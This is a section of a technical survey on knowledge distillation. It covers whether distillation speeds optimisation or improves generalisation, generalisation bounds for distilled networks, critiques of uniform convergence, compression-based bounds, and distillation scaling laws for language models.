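### Final accuracy and speed of training

Menon and colleagues argued that soft labels improve generalisation by removing label noise. Audrey Xie, Ludwig Schmidt and John Duchi argue in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* that the benefits lie "in optimization speed, not in generalization". They were partly responding to 2025 scaling-law experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which distillation gave no better student than direct training when data was plentiful.

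Their main theorems concern generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The teacher predicts $h(x\cdot\theta)$ from all the features $x$, where $h$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ in logistic regression. The student predicts $h(v\cdot\gamma)$ from a subset $v$ of the same features. When the teacher and student both train to convergence on the same $n$ examples, the distilled student is identical to one trained on the true labels.

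A short calculation shows why. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the weights of the directly trained student satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h(v_i\cdot\gamma)\,v_i=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,v_i.$$

For the distilled student, the teacher's predictions replace the labels $y_i$ on the right. But the fitted teacher $\hat\theta$ satisfies the same kind of equation for all its features:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i\cdot\hat\theta)\,x_i=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i.$$

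Since $v_i$ is part of $x_i$, this equation also holds when $v_i$ replaces the final $x_i$ on each side, so both students solve the same equation.

Suppose 70 of 100 patients recover, and the student can only give every patient the same probability of recovery. Direct training gives 0.70. A logistic-regression teacher with a constant term may give each patient a different probability, but its probabilities average exactly 0.70 on the data it was fitted to, so the distilled student also outputs 0.70. If the true recovery probabilities of these patients average 0.60, a student distilled from a Bayes teacher would output 0.60. The Bayes teacher contains information missing from the 100 labels, as in Menon and colleagues' experiments with known probabilities.

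The equality also requires a teacher that fits its training data without regularisation. Dao and colleagues' ridge-regression teacher doesn't meet this condition.

The final students are the same, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches them at different speeds. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi prove that the average of the student's weights over many steps varies less around its limit when the student trains on the teacher's labels, because those labels contain no noise. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) had already interpreted distillation in linear models as reducing variance.

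For example, suppose $y=x_1+0.5x_2+\text{noise}$, where the features and the noise all have variance 1 and the student uses only $x_1$. Near the optimum, the random error at each step has variance $0.25+1=1.25$ in direct training, but only 0.25 in distillation, where it comes only from the missing feature. The distilled student therefore needs about a fifth as many steps for the same precision.

Speed and generalisation are clearly distinct when SGD revisits a fixed dataset. But in the paper's other setting, every step uses a new example, and the teacher is the best possible for the whole population. A student that needs a fifth as many steps therefore needs a fifth as many examples, and one that does better after the same number of examples generalises better in the ordinary sense. The theorem therefore supports Menon and colleagues' claim for finite samples in this setting, although the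 two students differ only before they converge.

In Xie, Schmidt and Duchi's second model, the student approximates a large symmetric matrix by the outer product of a single vector with itself. The teacher is the best rank-$r$ approximation of the matrix. It keeps the largest component, so training on the teacher has the same optimum as training on the original matrix, but it removes many small components that slow down the early steps. With constant probability over the random starting point, distillation is at least as fast as training on the original matrix when the matrix is large enough for the desired precision.

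They tested the predictions on progressively harder tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, students with 100, 300 or 500 image components approached their final weights in fewer steps with distillation, even when the step size was tuned for ordinary training. They then used GPT-2 medium to teach GPT-2 small, training both on the same web text. The distilled student reached a given validation loss in fewer steps on every subset of the text. The reduction in steps was largest where the next word was hardest to predict, as expected if the saving comes from removing label noise.

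### Models in which distillation improves the student

Other results from 2025 and 2026 do find better students, because they make different assumptions. *Generalization Analysis of Linear Knowledge Distillation* (2026) studies a linear student on two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, when a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. It bounds the student's error rate and proves that learning from various teachers has a benefit over learning from hard labels. Logistic regression on separable hard labels has no finite minimum, because larger weights always lower the loss. The identical-student theorem assumes that a minimum exists, so it doesn't apply here.

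*High-Dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2025) derives the student's risk for unregularised linear regression when the teacher is arbitrary or learned from a different distribution. *Theoretical Characterization of Generalization in Knowledge Distillation* also allows the distributions to differ. It proves that even when they differ substantially, there may be conditions under which the distilled student generalises better than one trained alone.

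In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wendao Wu and colleagues study linear regression in which a teacher learns from $N$ noisy labels, and a student then learns from $n$ new inputs labelled by the teacher. They compare this student with one trained directly on $N$ noisy labels. Both students train with single-pass SGD.

With unlimited data for every model, they conclude that the distilled and directly trained students end up the same if and only if the student cannot represent any of the truth that the teacher misses. This is similar to the conclusion of Xie, Schmidt and Duchi. A student whose features are a subset of the teacher's always meets this condition. Suppose the truth is $x_1+x_2$, with independent features of variance 1, and the teacher has only $x_1$. A student with both features would learn the truth perfectly from true labels, but from this teacher it learns only $x_1$, which leaves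 a squared error of 1 however many inputs the teacher labels.

Distillation helps when $N$ is limited. SGD first learns the directions in which a model's features vary most. If the variance along the $k$-th direction falls as $k^{-a}$, SGD learns about $N^{1/a}$ directions from $N$ examples. With $a=2$ for the teacher and $a=4$ for the student, the teacher learns about 100 directions from 10,000 examples and the student learns about 10. If the teacher then labels unlimited inputs, the student can learn all the directions the teacher learned. In one case covered by the theorem, where the true signal is spread evenly over many directions, the excess risk falls as $N^{-1/2}$ with distillation and $N^{-1/4}$ without. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.1 at $N=10{,}000$.

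In a synthetic experiment with 100 dimensions, Wu and colleagues compared training directly on 2,000 noisy labels with training a student on 500,000 teacher-labelled inputs. The distilled student came close to the teacher's excess risk and did better than direct training, but it was also trained on 250 times as many inputs. They then trained models to predict a person's age from photographs in the UTKFace dataset. The teacher was a large vision transformer, and for each student they trained only a final linear layer on pretrained features. Distillation improved all the students. As the theory predicts, the gain was larger when the variance of the student's features fell off much faster than the teacher's.

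## Are the bounds informative for trained neural networks?

The exact results above cover linear models and very wide networks, while the general bounds also cover ordinary networks. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) calculates one for a small residual network. The network's test error was 0.8% on MNIST and 6.7% on CIFAR-10, and its observed generalisation gap was about 0.1. The standard bound on that gap was about $10^{15}$, which is too large to be informative.

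They then distilled the network into a student with the same architecture, adding a penalty for complexity and doubling the penalty's weight at each stage. The bound fell by a factor of roughly $10^{10}$ before the test error changed much. The distilled network's own bound is still about $10^5$, far above 1.

The drop suggests that the original network computes a far simpler function than its weights indicate. Hsu and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem that uses a simple student to draw conclusions about a complex teacher.

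### From a simple student to a complex teacher

Suppose we have $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $m$ further inputs $z_1,\dots,z_m$ from a distribution $Q$, which need no human labels. Let $t_k(x)$ and $f_k(x)$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for class $k$ at temperature $T$. The distillation distance is their average difference on the further inputs:

$$\Phi_m(t,f)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_k\lvert t_k(z_i)-f_k(z_i)\rvert.$$

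If the teacher picks the wrong class, it gives the true class $y$ a probability of at most one half. Its error rate is therefore at most twice the average of $1-t_y(x)$. Replacing the teacher's probability with the student's changes this by at most twice the average distance between their outputs, so

$$\Pr[\text{teacher is wrong}]\le2\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-f_y(x)\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k\lvert t_k(x)-f_k(x)\rvert.$$

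Lemma 1.1 replaces both expectations with sample averages. Let $C$ be the largest density ratio between $P$ and $Q$, $K$ the number of classes and $\mathcal T$ the class of possible teachers. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the teacher's error rate is at most the sum of

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1-f_{y_i}(x_i)\big)+2C\,\Phi_m(t,f),$$

$$\widetilde O\Big(\frac{\sqrt K}{T}\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)\Big)+\widetilde O\Big(\frac{CK^{3/2}}{T}\big[\mathrm{Rad}_m(\mathcal T)+\mathrm{Rad}_m(F)\big]\Big),$$

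$$6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\Big(1+C\sqrt{\frac nm}\Big),$$

where $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

The top line contains the quantities an engineer can measure, namely the probability the student assigns to incorrect labels and its distance from the teacher. A higher temperature reduces the complexity terms but flattens the student's probabilities. With ten classes, every probability approaches 0.1, and the term for incorrect labels approaches 1.8.

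The middle line contains the complexities. The student's complexity on the $n$ labelled examples is unavoidable, because the student has to predict true labels. The teacher appears only in the comparison with the student, which needs no labels, so the teacher's complexity has the subscript $m$. Generating more inputs and running both networks on them can shrink that term. The last line is the usual allowance for an unlucky sample, once for the labelled examples and once for the further inputs.

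With the complexities that Hsu and colleagues measured, the number of additional inputs would have to be enormous. The drop in the bound suggests that the teacher's complexity is $10^{10}$ times the student's. If both fall as one over the square root of the sample size, then with $C=4$ and ten classes, the teacher's term matches the student's only when $m$ is about $10^{23}$ times $n$. A complexity measure based on counting parameters would require far fewer inputs, because its initial value is much smaller than that of the norm-based measure.

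The teacher's complexity can also disappear from the bound if the engineer draws the $m$ inputs after training the teacher. The teacher is then fixed with respect to those inputs, so the contraction argument for a fixed teacher removes the complexity term. The lemma includes this term because it covers every teacher in $\mathcal T$ at once, even one trained on the same $m$ inputs.

### What the density ratio costs

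With $C=4$, an average distillation distance of 0.05 adds 0.4 to the bound on the teacher's error rate.

Hsu and colleagues prove that $C$ can be close to 4 if half the further inputs are uniform noise and the other half are training inputs with added Gaussian noise. For inputs with $D$ coordinates between 0 and 1 and a sufficiently smooth density, the standard deviation of the added noise is $n^{-1/(2+D)}$. This is small in low dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so with 50,000 images the standard deviation is above 0.99, which is enough to obscure the image. The correction to the value of 4 shrinks just as slowly as $n$ grows. The student would therefore have to match the teacher on inputs that are almost pure noise, where there is no reason to expect sensible outputs from either. Fresh unlabelled images from $P$ would be much better, since they make $C=1$.

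Hsu and colleagues also proved a bound that does not use the further inputs. The proof replaces the teacher with a narrower network, chosen using the teacher's weights and the training data, but the rate worsens from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/4}$. When they distilled a network and recalculated this bound, the bound still fell sharply, so the proof does not account for most of the simplification that distillation achieves.

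### Width and random labels

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. Hsu and colleagues checked this using margins. A margin is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. They divided each margin by a bound on the network's complexity, so a larger normalised margin means a better guarantee.

In one experiment, six-layer networks of width 64, 256 and 1,024 were trained on MNIST until none made a training error. Before distillation, the normalised margins were all close to zero and differed between widths, although width has little effect on test error. After distillation, the margins were well away from zero and nearly the same for all three widths. The dependence on width therefore came from the particular weights that training had found, and a student without this dependence could make nearly the same predictions.

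In the other test, they randomised 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels before training. Randomising 25% was enough to shrink the distilled network's normalised margins significantly. A useful measure should show this drop, because a network that has memorised random labels has no simple equivalent. The choice of students favours the method a little, because for each network they picked the student with the best margins near the bottom of the distribution.

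### The objection to uniform convergence

Better constants may not be enough to make the standard bounds informative. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, their test error approached 90%, the error rate for guessing among ten classes.

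A class that can fit almost any labels has nearly the largest possible Rademacher complexity, so the bound for the whole class is vacuous. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we can't fix this by assuming that training uses only a simple part of the class. If it did, training on random labels would have left a high training error.

The natural response was to let the bound depend on the weights that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on $n$ MNIST images, one at a time, until 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as many examples would cut the error by almost two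 thirds and raise the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds grew because the norms in them grew with the training set. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

They also proved that uniform convergence can fail completely, even for a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part and a noise part with $D$ coordinates. The signal is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise is Gaussian with variance $32/D$ per coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. One gradient step from zero gives the weights $2nu$ on the signal and $\sum_i y_ix_i^{\text{noise}}$ on the noise.

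The classifier's output on three kinds of input is easy to work out:

- On a new input, the signal contributes $4y$. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D=1{,}024\,n$ this is 1, so the classifier is wrong about 0.003% of the time.
- On a training input, the signal again contributes $4y$, and the noise now contributes about $32y$ because that very noise is part of the weights. The total is about $36y$, so the answer is right.
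- On a training input with its noise reversed, the noise contributes about $-32y$. The total is about $-28y$, so the answer is wrong.

The classifier therefore gets every example wrong in a dataset made by reversing the noise in its training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this dataset is just as likely as the original. A uniform bound has to hold for all the classifiers that training might return, on nearly every dataset, so it must allow for a classifier with almost no true error and a measured error of 1. Discarding every classifier with a noticeable true error doesn't help, because the classifiers that cause the problem have almost none.

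This argument concerns gaps in both directions, whereas a user only needs to know that the true error isn't much higher than the measured one. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that a one-sided bound could avoid the argument, but they know of no tool that produces one. Rademacher complexity doesn't, because symmetrisation bounds the gap by $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$ in either direction, so here $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$ has to be close to 1.

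The example applies to distillation because a teacher that reads only the signal would produce exactly these labels. Uniform convergence can therefore fail for teacher-matching risk even when the teacher is fixed and perfect. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different radius. Their results don't rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation, such as the complexity penalty that Hsu and colleagues put on their student.

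### Applying uniform convergence to a simpler model

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a simple classifier with a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that uniform convergence on the training data cannot extend this bound to the original classifier. Comparing the two classifiers on fresh unlabelled inputs does extend it, because they agree on nearly all of those inputs.

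*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) turns this into a general method. The method uses a surrogate, a simpler model tied to the trained one, and splits the trained model's generalisation gap into the surrogate's own gap, the difference between the two models' true risks, and the difference between their training errors. Only the surrogate's gap requires uniform convergence.

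One of their cases is linear regression with more features than examples, where the solution with the smallest weights fits even the noise in the labels. No class that is likely to contain this solution has a small uniform bound. Their surrogate is the solution that the same method would find if the labels had no noise. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under certain conditions on the feature variances.

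The surrogate is also what a student would learn by exactly fitting the outputs of a perfect linear teacher. In this setting, uniform convergence therefore explains why the distilled student generalises, but not why the model trained on noisy labels does. This explanation doesn't provide a computable guarantee, because nobody has the noise-free labels. Negrea and colleagues accept that other methods must explain the rest of the gap.

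### Supervision complexity

Supervision complexity, $S=y^\top G^{-1}y$, measures how hard the teacher's outputs $y$ (on a scale from $-1$ to $1$) are for a student with kernel matrix $G$ to fit. For a two-class student, Harutyunyan and colleagues also use it to bound the error rate on true labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this is at most

$$R(t)+\text{margin loss}+\frac{2\sqrt S+2}{\gamma n}\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G)}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M_0/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

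Here $R(t)$ is the teacher's error rate, $\mathrm{Tr}(G)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $G$, and $M_0$ grows only as $\gamma\sqrt n$. The margin loss is 0 on a training input where the student agrees with the teacher by more than $\gamma$. It rises to 1 as the student's output shrinks to zero, and stays at 1 when the two disagree.

If every input's feature vector has length 1, then $\mathrm{Tr}(G)=n$. With $n=10{,}000$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $S=25$, the complexity term is 0.24. If the teacher's outputs are random signs, $S$ is typically at least about $n$, and the term is at least about 4 for the same $n$ and $\gamma$.

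This gives another explanation of temperature's effect. A teacher that gives a class a probability of 0.9 produces a target of 0.8 at $T=1$ but only 0.27 at $T=4$. Smaller targets lower $S$, but a student that matches the 0.27 target exactly has a margin loss of 0.46 at $\gamma=0.5$. Lowering $\gamma$ in proportion raises the complexity term again, so shrinking all the targets equally does not improve the bound. Softer targets improve it only if they also fit the kernel better. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that they do. Complexity fell as temperature rose, even after correcting for the size of the targets.

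An ordinary network's gradients define a kernel, as they do for very wide networks, but this kernel changes during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues measured complexity for a small convolutional student on a two-class version of CIFAR-100. With the student's kernel at the start of training, the outputs of a fully trained 56-layer teacher were about as complex as random labels, so the bound is uninformative with that kernel. Complexity then fell for a while, but the theorem requires a kernel chosen independently of the data, and a kernel from later in training depends on the data. The later measurements therefore describe training but don't guarantee how well the student generalises.

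The bounds still led Harutyunyan and colleagues to a better training method, in which the student copies successive checkpoints from the teacher's own training because the finished teacher is too complex for it early on. On CIFAR-100, a small student reached 66.1% accuracy this way, compared with 59.9% when trained on the finished teacher's outputs and 47.3% on true labels. A stronger 20-layer residual student gained nothing (71.4% against 71.6%). Students whose final kernel more closely resembled the teacher's also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy had no clear relation to agreement with the teacher on the training inputs.

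### The information-theoretic bound

The bound of Li and He, $g_S\le g_T+\sigma\sqrt{2K_n}$, avoids function classes altogether. Here $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the expected gaps of student and teacher.

To prove this, let $H$ be the gap of a given model on a given dataset. For any $\lambda>0$, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds the average of $\lambda H$ under the student's process by $K_n$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda H}$ under the teacher's process. If $H$ has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation $\sigma$, that logarithm is at most $\lambda g_T+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2K_n}/\sigma$ gives the result.

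The divergence $K_n$ has two parts. The first compares the teacher-labelled dataset with the original, and is infinite if the teacher-labelled dataset can contain examples that have probability zero in the original. Soft labels cause this in classification, because the original dataset contains only hard labels. The second part compares the student's training with the teacher's on the same dataset, and is infinite if the student can learn functions that the teacher's training never produces. This is usually the case when a small network copies a large one.

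The assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Li and He justify the condition on $\sigma$ with a stable teacher whose training is deterministic. But if the teacher's training always returns the same function for a given dataset, $K_n$ is finite only if the student's training returns that function too. A useful version of the bound therefore needs the teacher's training to be random, and a form of stability that allows for this.

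Even when $K_n$ is finite, it can grow in proportion to $n$ for a perfect teacher. Suppose the most likely label has probability 0.9 on every input, and both teacher and student always predict it. The teacher-labelled dataset contains only these labels, while the original has other labels on about a tenth of its inputs. Each input adds $\ln(1/0.9)$ to the divergence, so $K_n\approx0.105\,n$. The teacher never changes, so $\sigma$ is $1/(2\sqrt n)$ for losses between 0 and 1, which is the lowest value that Li and He's stability result can give. The extra term is therefore 0.23 at every sample size.

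The student's gap in this example is also nonzero. Li and He define the gap as the student's true risk on real labels minus its empirical risk on the teacher's labels. The true risk is 0.1 and the empirical risk is 0, so the gap is 0.1 however many inputs there are. In this report's notation, they bound $R_P(f)-\widehat M_n(f)$, which includes the teacher's error as well as the generalisation gap.

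In Li and He's own linear example, the teacher adds fresh noise to its labels, so the part of $K_n$ that compares the datasets does not grow. In the example above, that part would also be zero if the teacher drew each label at random from the Bayes probabilities. The bound is thus smaller when the teacher's labels are as noisy as the originals, although Menon and colleagues showed that removing label noise is one of the main statistical benefits of distillation. Li and He call their bound non-vacuous because the extra term stays constant when $K_n$ grows in proportion to $n$, but that constant can still exceed any possible gap. They leave experiments to later work.

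### Bounds below 1 through compression

Compression has produced much smaller bounds. If a file of $L$ bits is enough to reconstruct a model, we can divide the failure probability $\delta$ among all possible files, giving each a share of $2^{-L}$. For losses between 0 and 1, the union bound then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le\widehat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

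The bound depends on the length of the file, not on the number of parameters. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.5 only if the file is no larger than about 5.4 kilobytes.

Than and Phan (2025) report in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound below 1 in 2017 for a three-layer network with random weights on MNIST. Zhou and colleagues later used off-the-shelf compression to get the first bound below 1 for a network trained on ImageNet. Than and Phan point out that a compression bound holds for the compressed model and not necessarily for the original.

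Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, close this gap with the triangle inequality. They bound the error of a simple surrogate $f$, then add an upper limit on how often $f$ disagrees with the original network $t$. They estimate this limit from fresh unlabelled inputs. If $f$ and $t$ agree on all of 10,000 such inputs, the exact binomial limit at 99% confidence is 0.05%. Hsu and colleagues use a similar idea, but here $t$ is fixed before the fresh inputs are drawn, so the bound does not depend on the complexity of $t$, and every constant is known.

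They certified an unmodified 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%:

| Method | Bound on error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | above $10^{19}$ |
| Partition-based bound | 91% |
| Compressed surrogate | 35% |
| Surrogate with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 28% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 17% |

The last three are real guarantees, but they depend heavily on held-out data. Training on a random subset and testing on the remaining examples in effect gives an ordinary test-set bound. The compressed surrogate started from a network trained on half the data, and the part covered by the compression bound took up only about 30 bytes. Bazinet and colleagues report that this part improved the pretrained network only marginally, if at all. The 35% figure therefore does little to explain why a network fitted to the whole training set generalises.

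Their language experiments use distillation, with DistilBERT and GPT-2 as teachers, fine-tuned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The students trained on some true labels and many teacher-labelled reviews, and their trainable parts compressed to about 2 kilobytes. The loss can't exceed 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the test loss was 0.010, so the bound excluded only losses near the maximum.

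The bound needs no complexity term if the engineer only wants to know whether a student can replace its teacher. Bazinet and colleagues reduced the same two models to 4 bits per weight and bounded the change in error rate at about 2 percentage points, using only the compressed models' disagreement with the originals on held-out reviews.

### Counting the bits a teacher supplies

For much larger models, *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measures a student's complexity by how much information its teacher had to supply. At each training step, the student generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate to accept, so that the accepted batch has the same distribution as the teacher's own text, and the student then trains on that batch.

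Anyone with the seed, the starting weights and the list of accepted candidates can repeat the training and recover the student exactly. Recording each choice takes about $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,f)$ bits for the batch, which is few while the teacher and student are close. The length of the list is roughly the sum of these divergences over training, and doesn't depend on the number of parameters or on how unpredictable the text is.

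For language models, the loss is the cross-entropy per token, which can exceed 1. The natural comparison is with a model that guesses uniformly, whose loss is $\ln V$, or 10.8 for a vocabulary of $V=50{,}000$ tokens. Qiu and colleagues use a bound in which the allowance for the gap is

$$c\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt c,$$

where $c$ is about $L\ln2$ divided by the number of real training tokens and $\Sigma$ reflects the variation of the loss. They train with 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently, and report files of around 1 bit per parameter. Then $c$ is about 0.035, and the allowance is 0.64 plus the term in $\Sigma$. Storing the weights at 4 bits each, which gave the previous best bounds, would make it 2.03 plus a term twice as large.

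The bound gets tighter as models grow to a billion parameters, because the file grows more slowly than the model. At a fixed loss, larger students even need shorter files in total. Repeating data loosens the bound. When Qiu and colleagues trained on the same 100 million tokens many times, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was tightest after about one pass.

The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, and it requires the student to learn from sampled text rather than from the teacher's full probabilities. Writing the file would be impractical because the computation needed to find an acceptable batch grows exponentially with the divergence. But the bound requires only the file's length, which Qiu and colleagues calculate by running the distillation and adding up the divergences.

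## Experiments that vary the number of teacher-labelled examples

Each bound calculated for a trained network applies to one transfer set, so measuring how error changes with $n$ in practice requires training students on different numbers of teacher-labelled inputs. In *Distilling Double Descent*, Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021) proved a bound for a student whose transfer set is much larger than the teacher's own training set, and tested the approach on images.

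### Hard labels on a large transfer set

In their Theorem 1, the teacher is fixed and the $n$ unlabelled inputs are independent draws from $P$. Let $R_t(f)$ be the student's error rate when the teacher's probabilities stand in for the true ones, and suppose training finds the student $\hat f$ in $F$ with the lowest empirical version of it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's true error rate $R(\hat f)$ exceeds the lowest possible error rate $R^*$ by at most

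$$O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}}\Big)+\Big[\min_{f\in F}R_t(f)-\min_{\text{all }f}R_t(f)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_x\lVert t(x)-p^{\phi}(x)\rVert_1.$$

The square-root term is the student's estimation error, which falls as the transfer set grows. The bracket is its approximation error, which is positive if no student in $F$ can match the teacher's labels everywhere. The last term is the teacher's error, but here $p^\phi$ is a transformed version of the Bayes probabilities $p^*$. The transformation $\phi$ must keep the same class most likely and must not reduce the margin between that class and any other.

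These two conditions are enough because a classifier only has to pick the right class. If the student picks class $j$ on an input where class $k$ is most likely, its excess error there is $p^*_k-p^*_j$. This is at most $p^\phi_k-p^\phi_j$, because $\phi$ never shrinks the gap between the most likely class and any other. Replacing $p^\phi$ with the teacher's probabilities $t$ adds at most $\lVert t-p^\phi\rVert_1$, and the usual uniform-convergence argument completes the bound.

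Turning the probabilities into a hard label is one such transformation, because it raises the probability of the most likely class to 1 and lowers the others to 0. If the Bayes probabilities for an input are 0.7 and 0.3, a teacher that outputs 1 and 0 is at distance 0.6 from them, and the bound of Menon and colleagues would include a penalty for that distance. In Cotter and colleagues' theorem, the penalty is zero, but it rises to 0.10 if the hard-label teacher picks a class other than the most likely one on 5% of inputs.

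Hard labels can still harm the student's performance through the approximation error. If a small student has to disagree with the teacher on the 0.7/0.3 input, that adds 0.4 to its distilled error under the Bayes probabilities but 1 under hard labels. Training on hard labels may therefore use up the student's limited capacity on inputs where the choice of class hardly matters.

Cotter and colleagues trained the teacher on one part of each dataset and had it label another. One of the datasets, SVHN, consists of photographed house numbers.

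| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with true labels, for the teacher | 16,500 | 72,526 | 256,233 |
| Teacher-labelled inputs, for the student | 33,500 | 531,862 | 1,024,934 |
| Test examples | 10,000 | 26,032 | 50,000 |

The experiments used residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a five-layer convolutional network on SVHN. In the main experiments, the teacher was the widest network, and the students had the same design with widths starting at 1/64 of the teacher's. The baselines were networks of the same widths as the students, trained directly on the teacher's smaller labelled set.

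On SVHN and ImageNet, narrow students did better than the directly trained networks with both soft and hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the hard-label students did not clearly do better at any width, and the soft-label students did better only when they were extremely narrow. Cotter and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting. They argue that distillation on a larger set helps by reducing overfitting, and their CIFAR-10 curves showed no range of widths where overfitting increased the test error. The CIFAR-10 transfer set was also only twice the size of the teacher's training set, compared with four times on ImageNet and seven times on SVHN. When they randomised 10% or 20% of the teacher's training labels to create more overfitting, the soft-label students clearly did better, but the result for hard labels was still debatable.

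Soft labels beat hard labels in every experiment. But in a further ImageNet test, hard labels from the widest teacher produced better students than soft labels from two narrower teachers with lower log-loss. In Menon and colleagues' teacher-depth experiment, the teacher with the lowest log-loss produced the best student. So neither rule for choosing a teacher holds in general.

Changing the width changes $F$, and therefore both the estimation error and the approximation error. The size of the transfer set stayed the same within each dataset, so these results support the theorem's trade-off but do not test its $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

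### Distillation scaling laws

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, varied the amount of data directly. They trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1. Each teacher had trained on a different part of the text from its students, which fits the fixed-teacher assumption.

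They measured cross-entropy on real text. Let $L_T$ be the teacher's loss, $N$ the student's number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens it trains on. The formula they fitted to 697 runs is

$$L_S=L_T+G\left(\frac{2{,}243}{N^{0.321}}+\frac{24{,}181}{D^{0.637}}\right)^{0.764},$$

$$G=L_T^{-2.55}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{1.315\,\widetilde L}\Big)^{11.1}\right)^{-47}.$$

Here $\widetilde L$ is the loss that the same student would reach by training directly on $D$ tokens of real text. A separate fit to 73 directly trained models gives

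$$\widetilde L=1.22+\left(\frac{3{,}355}{N^{0.408}}+\frac{18{,}186}{D^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452}.$$

For a student with 1 billion parameters, the two formulas predict these losses:

| Student's tokens | Direct training | Teacher with loss 2.2 | Teacher with loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.49 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 512 billion | 2.16 | 2.22 | 2.15 |
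| Unlimited | 2.08 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

A loss of 2.0 is about what the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher should reach. With few tokens, training on either teacher's outputs works better than direct training. Direct training overtakes the weaker teacher before 100 billion tokens and the stronger one at around 2 trillion, well beyond the range of the experiments. With unlimited data, a student trained on the best possible teacher only matches one trained directly, and a student of any other teacher does worse. This agrees with the theorem of Xie, Schmidt and Duchi that both methods produce the same student in simpler models.

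If a teacher already exists, distillation makes better use of compute than training the student directly, up to a compute threshold that rises with the size of the student. An engineer who has to train a teacher just to make one student would do better to train the student directly.

The study varied the number of examples, the student class and the teacher's error, but kept the source of the text the same. Under the formula, as the number of tokens $D$ grows from 8 to 512 billion, the student's excess loss over its teacher falls roughly as $D^{-0.5}$ with the weaker teacher in the table, but only as $D^{-0.18}$ with the stronger one.

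The exponents 0.637 and 0.764 multiply to 0.49, but this is not evidence that the experiments followed the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of the standard bounds. The excess could follow that exponent only if the term in $D$ were larger than the term in $N$, which for a billion-parameter student requires fewer than about 1.4 million tokens. The experiments used at least a thousand times as many. In that range, nearly all the effect of extra data comes through $\widetilde L$.

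The excess also differs from the generalisation gap. More tokens mean more training steps as well as more examples, so part of the improvement comes from better optimisation. Most of the models at 20 tokens per parameter were trained without repeating any text, so the loss on each new batch already estimates the loss on new text, and there is little gap to measure.

### When the teacher is too strong

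A better teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Lowering $L_T$ reduces the first term of the formula but raises $G$. For a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, lowering the teacher's loss from 2.2 to 2.0 raises the student's predicted loss from 2.45 to 2.47. The change is small, but Busbridge and colleagues saw the same effect in their measurements.

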